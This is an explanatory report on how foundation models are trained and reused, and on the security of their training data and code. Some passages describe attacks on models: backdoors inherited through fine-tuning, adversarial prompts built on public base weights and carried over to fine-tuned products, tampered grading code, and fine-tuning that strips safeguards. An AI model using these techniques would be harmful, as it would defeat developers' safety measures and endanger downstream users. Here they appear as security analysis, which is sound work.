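# Language models as the basis of other AI programs, and the security of their training data and code

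## What is a foundation model, and how is one trained?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Few organisations can afford to train a large one from scratch, so most companies and public bodies that want AI in their software build on a model that someone else has trained. Much software therefore depends on the data and code behind a small number of models. A thief who copies that data and code gains years of other people's work, and an intruder who secretly alters them may change the behaviour of every program built on the resulting models. How serious these risks are depends on what the data and code consist of and who can access them.

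### Models, weights and foundation models

A language model represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next by multiplying and adding billions of stored numbers, called weights. Training produces the weights, and for practical purposes they are the model, because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. Developers state a model's size as its number of weights, so a "32B" model has 32 billion.

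The term "foundation model" comes from Stanford University, where Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) defined it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. The techniques were decades old, but the scale was new. Language researchers had also changed how they worked. From about 2019, they started from a shared model, such as Google's BERT, instead of building a separate one for each task.

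The Stanford group considered other names but found "language model" too narrow, because the same approach already worked for images and protein sequences. "General-purpose model" did not convey that such a model is unfinished until somebody adapts it. "Foundation" also served as a warning about safety and security, because a building is only as sound as what it stands on. The group added that nobody yet understood these models well enough to say whether the foundation was trustworthy.

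### How other programs use one

A product can call a foundation model through a paid interface. It sends text over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and send text back, so the weights never leave the developer's machines. The product's makers steer the model with a prompt, an instruction that they put in front of the user's text. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this practical in 2020. It had 175 billion weights and could do many tasks passably from a description alone. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated this ability.

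Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller dataset, such as a law firm's contracts. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service that runs on their own servers. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights, users can fine-tune it on their own machines.

Many users of open-weight models run the downloaded copy unchanged. Nextcloud, an open-source collaboration platform whose customers include Germany's federal government, bundles a small model called Olmo 3 with its software, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*. An organisation can then summarise its email on its own hardware without sending anything to an outside AI company. The developer cannot fix a downloaded copy remotely, whereas a change to a model behind a paid interface can reach every customer at once. A program that relies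 on a foundation model in any of these ways is a downstream product.

### Collecting and filtering the text

A training pipeline is the data, code, machines and procedures that turn raw text into a finished model. Olmo 3's pipeline is a good example because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published nearly all of it. Ai2 released the models in November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights. They are small by the standards of late 2026, and the leading commercial developers publish no comparable account, so Olmo 3 is poor evidence of how large those developers' pipelines are. It is better evidence of the order of the stages, because *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes another fully published model, lists the same stages in the same order.

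The raw material is mostly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 104 of its snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents. They added 238 million PDFs that Ai2's crawler had gathered, mainly from academic sites, as well as scientific preprints, Wikipedia articles and code from GitHub. Anyone who publishes a web page, edits a Wikipedia article or posts code can therefore put text into the pipeline without dealing with the developer.

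Some developers also buy text, which means the seller has a copy of that part of the training data as well. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training mix made up overwhelmingly of open collections, but it includes a commercially licensed one, Genios.

Extraction strips out a page's layout code and leaves the text. Simple rules then delete spam, adult sites, and pages that are very short, very repetitive or not in English. In the Olmo pipeline, these rules left 38.8 billion web documents. Removing exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass deleted repeated passages such as headers and footers, which made up 14% of the remaining text. Small classifier programs then sorted the 9.7 billion surviving documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. Together with the PDFs, code and other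 sources, these documents form Dolma 3, a corpus of 9.3 trillion tokens.

To find a good mixture of the sources in the pool, the team trained many small models, each with 30 million weights, on different proportions of those sources. They fitted a formula to the results to predict how a model trained on any other mixture would score on tests. They also dropped the worst pages and repeated the best up to seven times. The resulting dataset, Dolma 3 Mix, has 5.9 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% PDFs, 7% code, and small amounts of mathematics and encyclopedic text.

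Most of the raw pages are public, so the assets at this stage are what the developer has added: the filters, the cleaned pool and the mixing recipe. Staff have access to all three. Human annotators helped decide which kinds of PDF contain private information (a bank statement does, but the authors' names on a conference paper are meant to be public). Outside software does much of the processing. One open-source package extracts the text, another sorts it, and Google's Gemma 3 model screened the PDFs for personal data. The people who write and distribute this software have some influence over what passes the filters.

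### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. The training program shows the model a passage and checks what probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of T tokens the error, or loss, is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is zero if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1, and grows as those probabilities fall. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and takes the next batch. For the 32B model a batch held about 8 million tokens and the run covered 5.5 trillion, which makes well over half a million adjustments. The run took nine and a half days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024.

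Two shorter stages followed. In midtraining, the model was trained on 100 billion tokens of harder material from a separate pool of 2.2 trillion. About a third was high-quality web pages and PDFs, and more than half was synthetic, or generated by software, usually another language model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. Midtraining used less than 2% as much text as pretraining, yet it raised the 7B model's average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. The last stage used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. It mixed in very long documents and extended the input the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000.

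Here the assets are the training code, its settings (such as the batch size and the size of each adjustment), the machines, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Some of the know-how is in details that look trivial. In one small trial, the Olmo team used midtraining data that still contained the special markers that separate turns of a chat. The model then put those markers into its answers. The scoring program could not read the answers, so the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0.

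Besides staff, whoever operates the computing cluster can reach these assets, and for many developers that is a cloud company. The people who write PyTorch, the open-source library that the Olmo training code uses, have less direct access. They never log in, but their code runs inside the training program, which handles the data and the weights.

### Post-training

A pretrained model continues the text it is given, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The later training stages turn it into an assistant. Ai2 made several versions of Olmo 3, and the numbers here are for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

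In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples that pair a request with a good answer. The 32B model trained on about 2.25 million of them. The requests came largely from public collections, including WildChat, a record of people's real conversations with chatbots. Two Chinese open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can transfer other traits along with skill. The Olmo team deleted answers that mentioned other developers, as well as reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

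Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. The Olmo 3 team built 200,000 pairs. They took each better answer from Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and each worse one from a model of the same family about a fiftieth of its size. By then, training Olmo 3 further to imitate the large model's reasoning made it worse, but contrasting the large model's answers with poor ones improved it. This finding is an algorithmic insight, meaning knowledge that makes models better or cheaper to train, and an employee could memorize it and take it elsewhere.

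Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, grading code gives each a reward r, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to how far its reward is from the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r).

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight earn the same reward, there is nothing to learn, and the Olmo code discards the group. The grader compares mathematics answers with a known solution and runs the model's programs against tests. For open-ended chat, another copy of Qwen 3 32B scores each answer from 0 to 1.

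This stage used about 105,000 prompts from more than a dozen collections. vLLM, an open-source package, generated the answers, and the programming tests ran on AWS Lambda, an Amazon cloud service. The grading code deserves as much attention as the weights, because a mistake in it causes training to reward wrong answers.

After the first release, the team resumed the reinforcement-learning run from a saved checkpoint and trained for another 21 days on 224 processors. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 20 points higher than the first release on a test of following precise instructions.

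### Evaluation and release

Developers evaluate models throughout development, using test scores to choose between data mixtures, settings and checkpoints. The Olmo team used 43 sets of test tasks for the base model, and evaluation took between 10 and 20% of their computing budget while they were working out the recipe for the later stages. Tests lose their value once the answers are in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues searched their midtraining data for such leaks and found many, including complete test sets, in well-known public collections that they had reused. The leaks inflated some scores but not others. This material could have got there without anyone planting it, but its presence in widely shared data suggests that developers who reuse a dataset often do not know in detail what it contains.

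Ai2 released the weights and data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and the code on GitHub. Hugging Face and GitHub now host the copies that others download.

### What closed, open-weight and fully open developers publish

A closed developer, such as OpenAI with its main commercial models, sells access and keeps the weights private. An open-weight developer releases the weights but usually little else. These models are often called "open source", but most of their makers keep the datasets and training process private, as The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* points out. They may not release all the weights either. Alibaba, for example, released the finished Qwen 3 32B but not the pretrained model it was built from. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) uses "fully open" to mean that the training data, code and weights are all public. These are the usual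 patterns, though individual developers depart from them.

| Asset | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open (Olmo 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | No, only access to the running model | Yes | Yes |
| Pretrained model and other checkpoints | No | Sometimes the pretrained model | Yes, from every stage |
| Pretraining data | No | Rarely | Yes, both the pool and the mixes |
| Post-training data | No | Rarely | Yes |
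| Filters and mixing recipes | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Training code and settings | No | Sometimes in part | Yes, with logs |
| Grading and evaluation code | Sometimes in part | Sometimes in part | Yes |

The published Olmo mixes are reconstructions of the data the training runs sampled, a small gap in an otherwise full record. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks models asset by asset, lists the pretraining and fine-tuning data of Olmo 3.1 Think as public. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, also comes with downloadable versions of all its training datasets. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five much smaller models with their code and intermediate checkpoints.

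People still disagree about how much a developer must share for a model to count as "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, accepts training data that the developer documents but cannot share. Stricter European proposals would require every training token to be freely redistributable. The German–English model whose training data includes the licensed Genios text meets the Initiative's standard but not the stricter one.

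### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means keeping data, code and weights from people who should not have them. If an employee of the German project posted the Genios corpus online, confidentiality would be lost, but the model would work as before. Integrity means keeping data, code and weights free of unauthorised changes. If an intruder rewrote some of the programming tests in the Olmo grading code so that faulty programs passed, the next model would learn to write faulty programs, even though nothing had leaked.

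Some people can do only one of the two kinds of harm. A contractor who can read a dataset but not edit it can only leak it. A website owner cannot see the developer's code, but she could influence the training data if the next crawl includes her pages. Someone who writes a software package that runs inside the pipeline is less likely to be noticed and better able to do harm, since the package may be able to copy files as well as change them.

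Publishing everything removes most of the confidentiality problem, since nobody needs to steal Dolma 3, but leaves the integrity problem unchanged. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a set of models that another team trained on Dolma 3 Mix and then tuned on Ai2's post-training data, and the German project also draws on the Dolma 3 pools. Outsiders can inspect a public corpus and compare copies of it, which they cannot do with a closed developer's data. If they failed to notice an unauthorised change, it would affect models that Ai2 had no part in making.

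## How many products rest on the same few models, and what do they inherit?

Nobody keeps a register of which products use which models. Researchers have instead counted models and downloads on Hugging Face, which covers only the open part of the market, and US congressional investigators have asked a few companies directly.

### Families of models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. People who upload a model can tag it with the name of its parent, the model they started from. The researchers used these tags to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

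A newer count runs to February 2026. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, retrieved records of 2.56 million models and found usable family links for about 750,000. After cleaning the data, they had a network of 685,139 models of five types.

| Type | What its maker did to the parent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing: it lists no parent, and others descend from it | 61,386 |
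| Fine-tuned | Continued the training, which changes the weights | 243,502 |
| Adapter | Left the weights alone and trained a small add-on | 270,177 |
| Quantized | Rounded the weights so that the model needs less memory | 124,908 |
| Merged | Combined the weights of several models by arithmetic | 14,455 |

(The numbers add up to more than the total, presumably because some models count under more than one type.)

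Most models have no descendants, and a few have many. Among models with at least five direct descendants, the share with at least k falls roughly as k^(−0.92). By that formula, about 12% of these models have 50 or more direct descendants, and 1.4% have 500 or more.

Wei and colleagues also found that 43.7% of the network, nearly 300,000 models, forms a single connected group. The group contains several base models that different companies trained separately, including Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. Models with more than one parent connect these families, such as Nvidia's Eagle 2.5, which draws on both a Google image model and a Qwen language model. Inheritance runs only from parent to child, so a flaw in BERT would not reach Qwen's descendants.

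To see whether builders start from a derivative or go back to its parent, the same team scored each model that had both a parent and descendants:

MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z).

One score compares how many new models were built, in the 90 days after a model's release, on that model alone, on its parent alone, and on both. It averaged −0.53, so builders mostly went back to the parent. The average is this low partly because a popular base has thousands of derivatives, and each one's score counts the others against it. Even so, a flaw in a popular base model would usually reach far more models than a flaw in one of its derivatives.

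### Downloads and paid interfaces

Many of these models have hardly any users. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring use by analysing Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. For most comparisons they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because software fetches many of these automatically. For example, the vLLM package downloads OPT-125M, a small, dated model, for its automated tests, and hardly anybody uses those copies.

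Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of model downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal, and independent developers and online communities had taken much of what they lost. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together had 14% of recent downloads. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers as a whole accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. Concentration had been falling for years but began to rise again in 2025.

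Longpre and colleagues also found groups that repackage other people's models, converting them into forms that run on ordinary computers. Three of these groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than any developer of original models. An attacker who altered its files could therefore reach more machines than one who altered the original models at most AI companies.

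Figures for paid interfaces are much less detailed. Longpre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, but it doesn't break these shares down by developer. If the estimate is roughly right, the detailed studies of Hugging Face cover the smaller part of the market. Closed models also still led on capability in September 2026. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), they took the top four places on one widely used index, and open-weight models took the next four.

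Some companies are switching to open-weight models to cut costs. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, gives the example of Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June because of what it paid for AI models. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

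### American companies and Chinese models

In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives began asking American companies about such choices. Their Republican chairmen set out the answers in a joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

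Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so a survey of AI spending would miss them. Download counts would also miss most of this use, because Airbnb can serve all its customers from a single download.

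Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the chairmen also put Chinese models at 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year. Longpre and colleagues' figure was 17.1%, but the two are not directly comparable because the House figure covers a later year and the earlier ranking lists repackagers under their own names. A Qwen model downloaded from lmstudio-community, for example, does not count as Chinese in that ranking.

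The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that models are worse because a model can be downloaded once, renamed and built into other products where nobody can trace it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. The chairmen were arguing for restrictions and presented the three companies as illustrations, so their report shows that some large firms depend on these models, but not how many.

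Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expects the pattern to spread. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he says that companies will always put a lower initial cost ahead of security.

### What a descendant inherits

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and changes them:

child's weights = parent's weights + Δ,

where Δ is everything the further training altered. Whatever the parent's weights contain passes to the child unless Δ happens to overwrite it. A quantized copy differs from its parent only by rounding, and an adapter leaves the parent's weights complete underneath the add-on.

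Developers build on existing models to inherit their abilities. Anysphere said that its Composer 2 model, which it built on a Moonshot model, performed comparably to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of inheritance. The researchers fine-tuned models on one task after another. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and they found that a child model kept this increase from its parent even though the child was trained on a different task.

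Laufer and colleagues report a "family resemblance" between related models, based on the tags and descriptions that people attach to them. These may match even where the models behave differently, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of shared behavior than it sounds.

Faults can pass down in the same way. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when the request mentions a politically sensitive topic. That finding is about the original models, so it gives Airbnb and Cursor a reason to test their own versions but does not show that those versions have the fault.

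The evidence is more direct for adversarial prompts, which are inputs optimised to make a model misbehave. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which prompts optimised on a pretrained model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts optimised on unrelated models did. So even if a company keeps its fine-tuned weights secret, an attacker can download the public base model, use its weights to search for a prompt that works, and then try that prompt on the company's product.

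A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Whether it comes from poisoned data or from tampering with the model file, it is also stored in the weights, so in principle models built from that model inherit it. Knowing which base model was used can help to find a backdoor. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2026 detection method that compares a suspect model with its base and works less well without the base's weights.

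Fine-tuning can remove inherited behaviour when someone deliberately targets it. According to the chairmen's report, it cost about $4,400 to strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model of Zhipu, another Chinese developer. The model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Fine-tuning can therefore remove protections too, which is a risk for builders who start from a derivative of a well-behaved model and assume it kept the good behaviour.

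Removing a flaw that nobody knows about is harder. The training loss depends only on the examples in the fine-tuning set, so if a law firm fine-tunes a model on its contracts and no contract contains the trigger, nothing in the training directly penalises the backdoored answer. Changes made for other reasons might weaken the backdoor, but the firm would have no way of knowing.

### One repair for many products

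Sharing a base model also has a security advantage, because a single repair can serve every company that uses it. If a thousand companies each trained their own model, each would have to find and fix its own flaws. When customers use a shared model through a paid interface, they all get the repair at once.

Repairs to open-weight models reach products more slowly. The developer can publish corrected weights, but every repackager then has to convert them, and every company that fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the work and test the result. An adapter trained for the old weights may not work well with the new ones. DoorDash's estimates suggest the switch would take some products almost no time and others up to half a year. Some software would never switch, judging by the automated downloads of models from before 2023 that Longpre and colleagues had to filter out.

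### Dependence on access and on hosts

A product can also fail because its builder loses access to a sound model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1, so anyone whose product relied on them needed a substitute for nearly three weeks.

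A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer or a government decides later, but it has no guarantee that it can use the next version. The House chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

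Many builders who use downloadable models still depend on an outside company, because they pay a host to run the model for them. One such host, Fireworks AI, has more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6, 2026. In the second, on October 24, intruders went through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. They reached a limited number of customers' datasets, unfinished models, and secrets such as the keys that let one program log in to another. Fireworks found no impact on the service that runs models for customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). The company blames a group that wanted to sell stolen access to language models.

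*Fireworks AI incident* (2026) is the note-taking company Notion's own account. Notion had used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify customers' AI chats for a feature that showed them how they used AI. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks the day after. On November 6, Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved, and the final dataset included chat transcripts. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts carried no label showing who had written them. Notion's deletion on November 4 did not remove the copies that the intruders already had.

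*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that two other customers, Uber and Cursor, had given Fireworks access to their own storage. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and an attacker used Fireworks' valid login details to read drivers' licence data there without setting off Uber's alerts. Breach notices in three US states list about 7,870 people, but Uber has not given a total. A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from Cursor's coding agent. Somebody used login details in those records to place a tampered add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's stored copy of its add-on marketplace. The breach of confidential data at Fireworks thus led to tampering with software that Cursor offered to its users.

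None of this required a fault in a base model. Organisations that run a downloaded model on their own hardware, as Nextcloud's customers can, avoid this risk but have to secure the hardware themselves.

### Finding out which model is underneath

Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and users learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the model. Before then, a company building on Composer 2 could not have learned this from the product's name.

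Builders who download a model often have little more information about its origins. Hugging Face does not require uploaders to name a parent model or verify the ones they name. A model can have a descriptive page, called a model card, but Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives have a card whose wording suggests that software wrote it. Licences are also an unreliable guide to a model's origins. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms, yet Gemma derivatives that carry a different licence most often carry one without those terms.

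Even a builder who identifies the base model may learn little about what it was trained on. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

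Researchers have therefore developed tests that infer a model's parent from the model itself. Those that require the least access use only the model's answers. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a target model and its candidate ancestors the same unfinished sentences and compare the next tokens they produce. If one candidate's tokens match the target's more closely than chance would explain, the test moves that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and examines the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate stands out. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 names on average.

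That result is strong, but the test conditions were favourable. The true ancestors were always among the candidates, and the largest models had 3 billion weights, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion. The researchers also used only models with a stated parent, because they needed to know the right answers. The trials therefore provide little evidence about models whose makers try to hide where they came from.

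Ogawa and colleagues set themselves the harder task of working out which model came first. Their test needs the probabilities that each model assigns to a known answer, which some paid interfaces return. Let S be the average log-probability that a model gives to each token of the answer. For a task with n examples, the difference between models f and m is

δ(f → m) = (1/n) Σ (Sₘ − S_f).

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on law to make model A, and then fine-tunes A on medicine to make model B. B is better than A only at medicine, but better than the base model at both subjects, so A is B's parent and the base model is an earlier ancestor. A is worse than B at medicine, which shows that A does not descend from B.

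The researchers tried this on 25 small model families they made themselves. The test picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with 12.5 to 17% for guessing. That accuracy requires the actual fine-tuning examples. The method also assumes that the tester has every model in the family and knows every task they were trained on, and it cannot handle merged models. An auditor with a supplier's training records might meet these conditions, but a company choosing a model from a website would not.

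Neither experiment deals with deliberate deception, but *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds. A thief may fine-tune a stolen model through several generations, or delete some of its weights, to disguise its origin. Or someone may falsely claim to have made the parent of a successful model. The paper's test subtracts the child model's weights from the parent's and uses the difference to build a third model. If the child really descends from the parent, the parent's responses to a set of test questions should match the combined contributions of the child and the third model. The test requires both models' weights and the weights from which the parent's training began. Under the proposed scheme, a trusted authority obtains the suspect model's weights through a legal complaint, so the test is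 more useful to the owner of a stolen model than to a customer who wants to know what they are buying.

The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which the buyer would receive with it. Anysphere knew which model it had built Composer 2 on, so it could have filled in such a list without running any tests. A company further down the supply chain could only copy what its supplier had written. Signing model files would not verify the list, because a signature can show who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not which model the publisher started from.

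## Why are training data and training code worth stealing?

A thief who copies a finished model's weights can run the model the same day on suitable hardware, fine-tune it and sell products built on it, without paying for any of the research. But the thief has only that one model, which becomes outdated as its developer releases better ones.

Stolen training methods help a developer that already has computers and staff to build a better model, and the developer can use them again for the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Somebody who had stolen the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could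 have made every later model of their own more useful. Someone who has a model's weights can also work out some of the methods used to train it.

The raw web text in training data is mostly public, so the valuable part is what the developer has bought, commissioned or refined. A rival who copies a set of medical problems that doctors wrote and solved doesn't have to pay doctors to write another. The rival also learns what the developer is working on, since a large order of medical problems suggests a medical product. A thief doesn't need the whole corpus, because a small set can make a large difference to a model, as Olmo 3's midtraining data did.

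### What developers spend

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of that went on research and development, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly $10 billion went on computing power and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI. The quarterly figure includes the cost of running models for customers as well as training them. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according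 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

AI developers spend only a small part of their research compute budgets on the training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of the models it released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates for final runs are rough, because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the companies used their processors and what they paid to rent them. But the shares would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that most of the money is spent on finding out what works. A thief who gets the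 resulting code, settings and notes can skip some of that work, including the experiments that failed.

Spending on human-made data is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports revenue of over $1 billion at Surge AI, which supplies data that people have written or graded. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, but this includes the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. The two companies could be spending much less on human writing and grading alone.

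### What RAND means by an algorithmic insight

In a July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition covers both the idea and the code that implements it, but excludes weights, raw datasets, hardware and methods already public. For example, it would include a secret method of cleaning web pages but not the cleaned pages.

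The report divides these insights into three categories:

- Pretraining and training-time insights change what a model learns from or how it learns. Examples are a new model design or a better way to filter text.
- Post-training insights improve a model that has finished pretraining, usually at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback belongs here.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers, for example by rounding its weights or prompting it to reason step by step.

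How easily an insight leaks depends on how complex it is, how many people need access to it, where it is kept (in code, in documents or in someone's head), and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. Its value to a thief depends on how well it works on other models and hardware, and how long it will be before a better technique replaces it or somebody else discovers it.

The Olmo team found that contrasting a strong model's answers with a weak model's can help when imitation no longer does. Ai2 published this finding, so it never was a secret. If Ai2 had kept it secret, everyone working on post-training would still have needed to know it, and any of them could have passed it on in one sentence. An outsider could hardly have inferred it from the finished model's answers. It would probably have worked for other developers too, since any developer can find a strong model and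 a weak one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to memorize, but a thief who copied the files would have a working pipeline. Their report draws on the views of 20 experts and does not try to estimate the value of any particular insight.

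### How much compute better methods save

One way to estimate a price is to ask how much compute better methods have saved in the past. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted passages from Wikipedia and from a standard collection of English text. The researchers then fitted a formula for each model's prediction error:

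L = A / (N_eff)^α + B / (D_eff)^β.

Here N_eff is the model's size and D_eff the amount of training data, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. A newer model therefore counts as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. The growth rate of these factors shows how fast methods improved. By this estimate, which covers only pretraining, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

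At that rate, a developer whose methods are m months old needs 2^(m/8) times as much compute as the leader for the same result, which is 4 times as much at 16 months. If the leader's run costs $100 million, the other developer's would cost $400 million at the same prices, so stealing the leader's methods would save $300 million on one run. Across the confidence interval, the saving ranges from about $120 million to $820 million.

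Later estimates disagree by much more than that. Epoch AI points out that the formula assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the true growth rate up to nine times slower. At that rate, being 16 months behind would add only about $17 million to the cost. Other estimates are much higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, quotes a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the research non-profit MIRI, tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach each of several scores on a capability index. The table applies each rate to the same $100 million run. It also includes a figure that Epoch AI derived from experiments in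 Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

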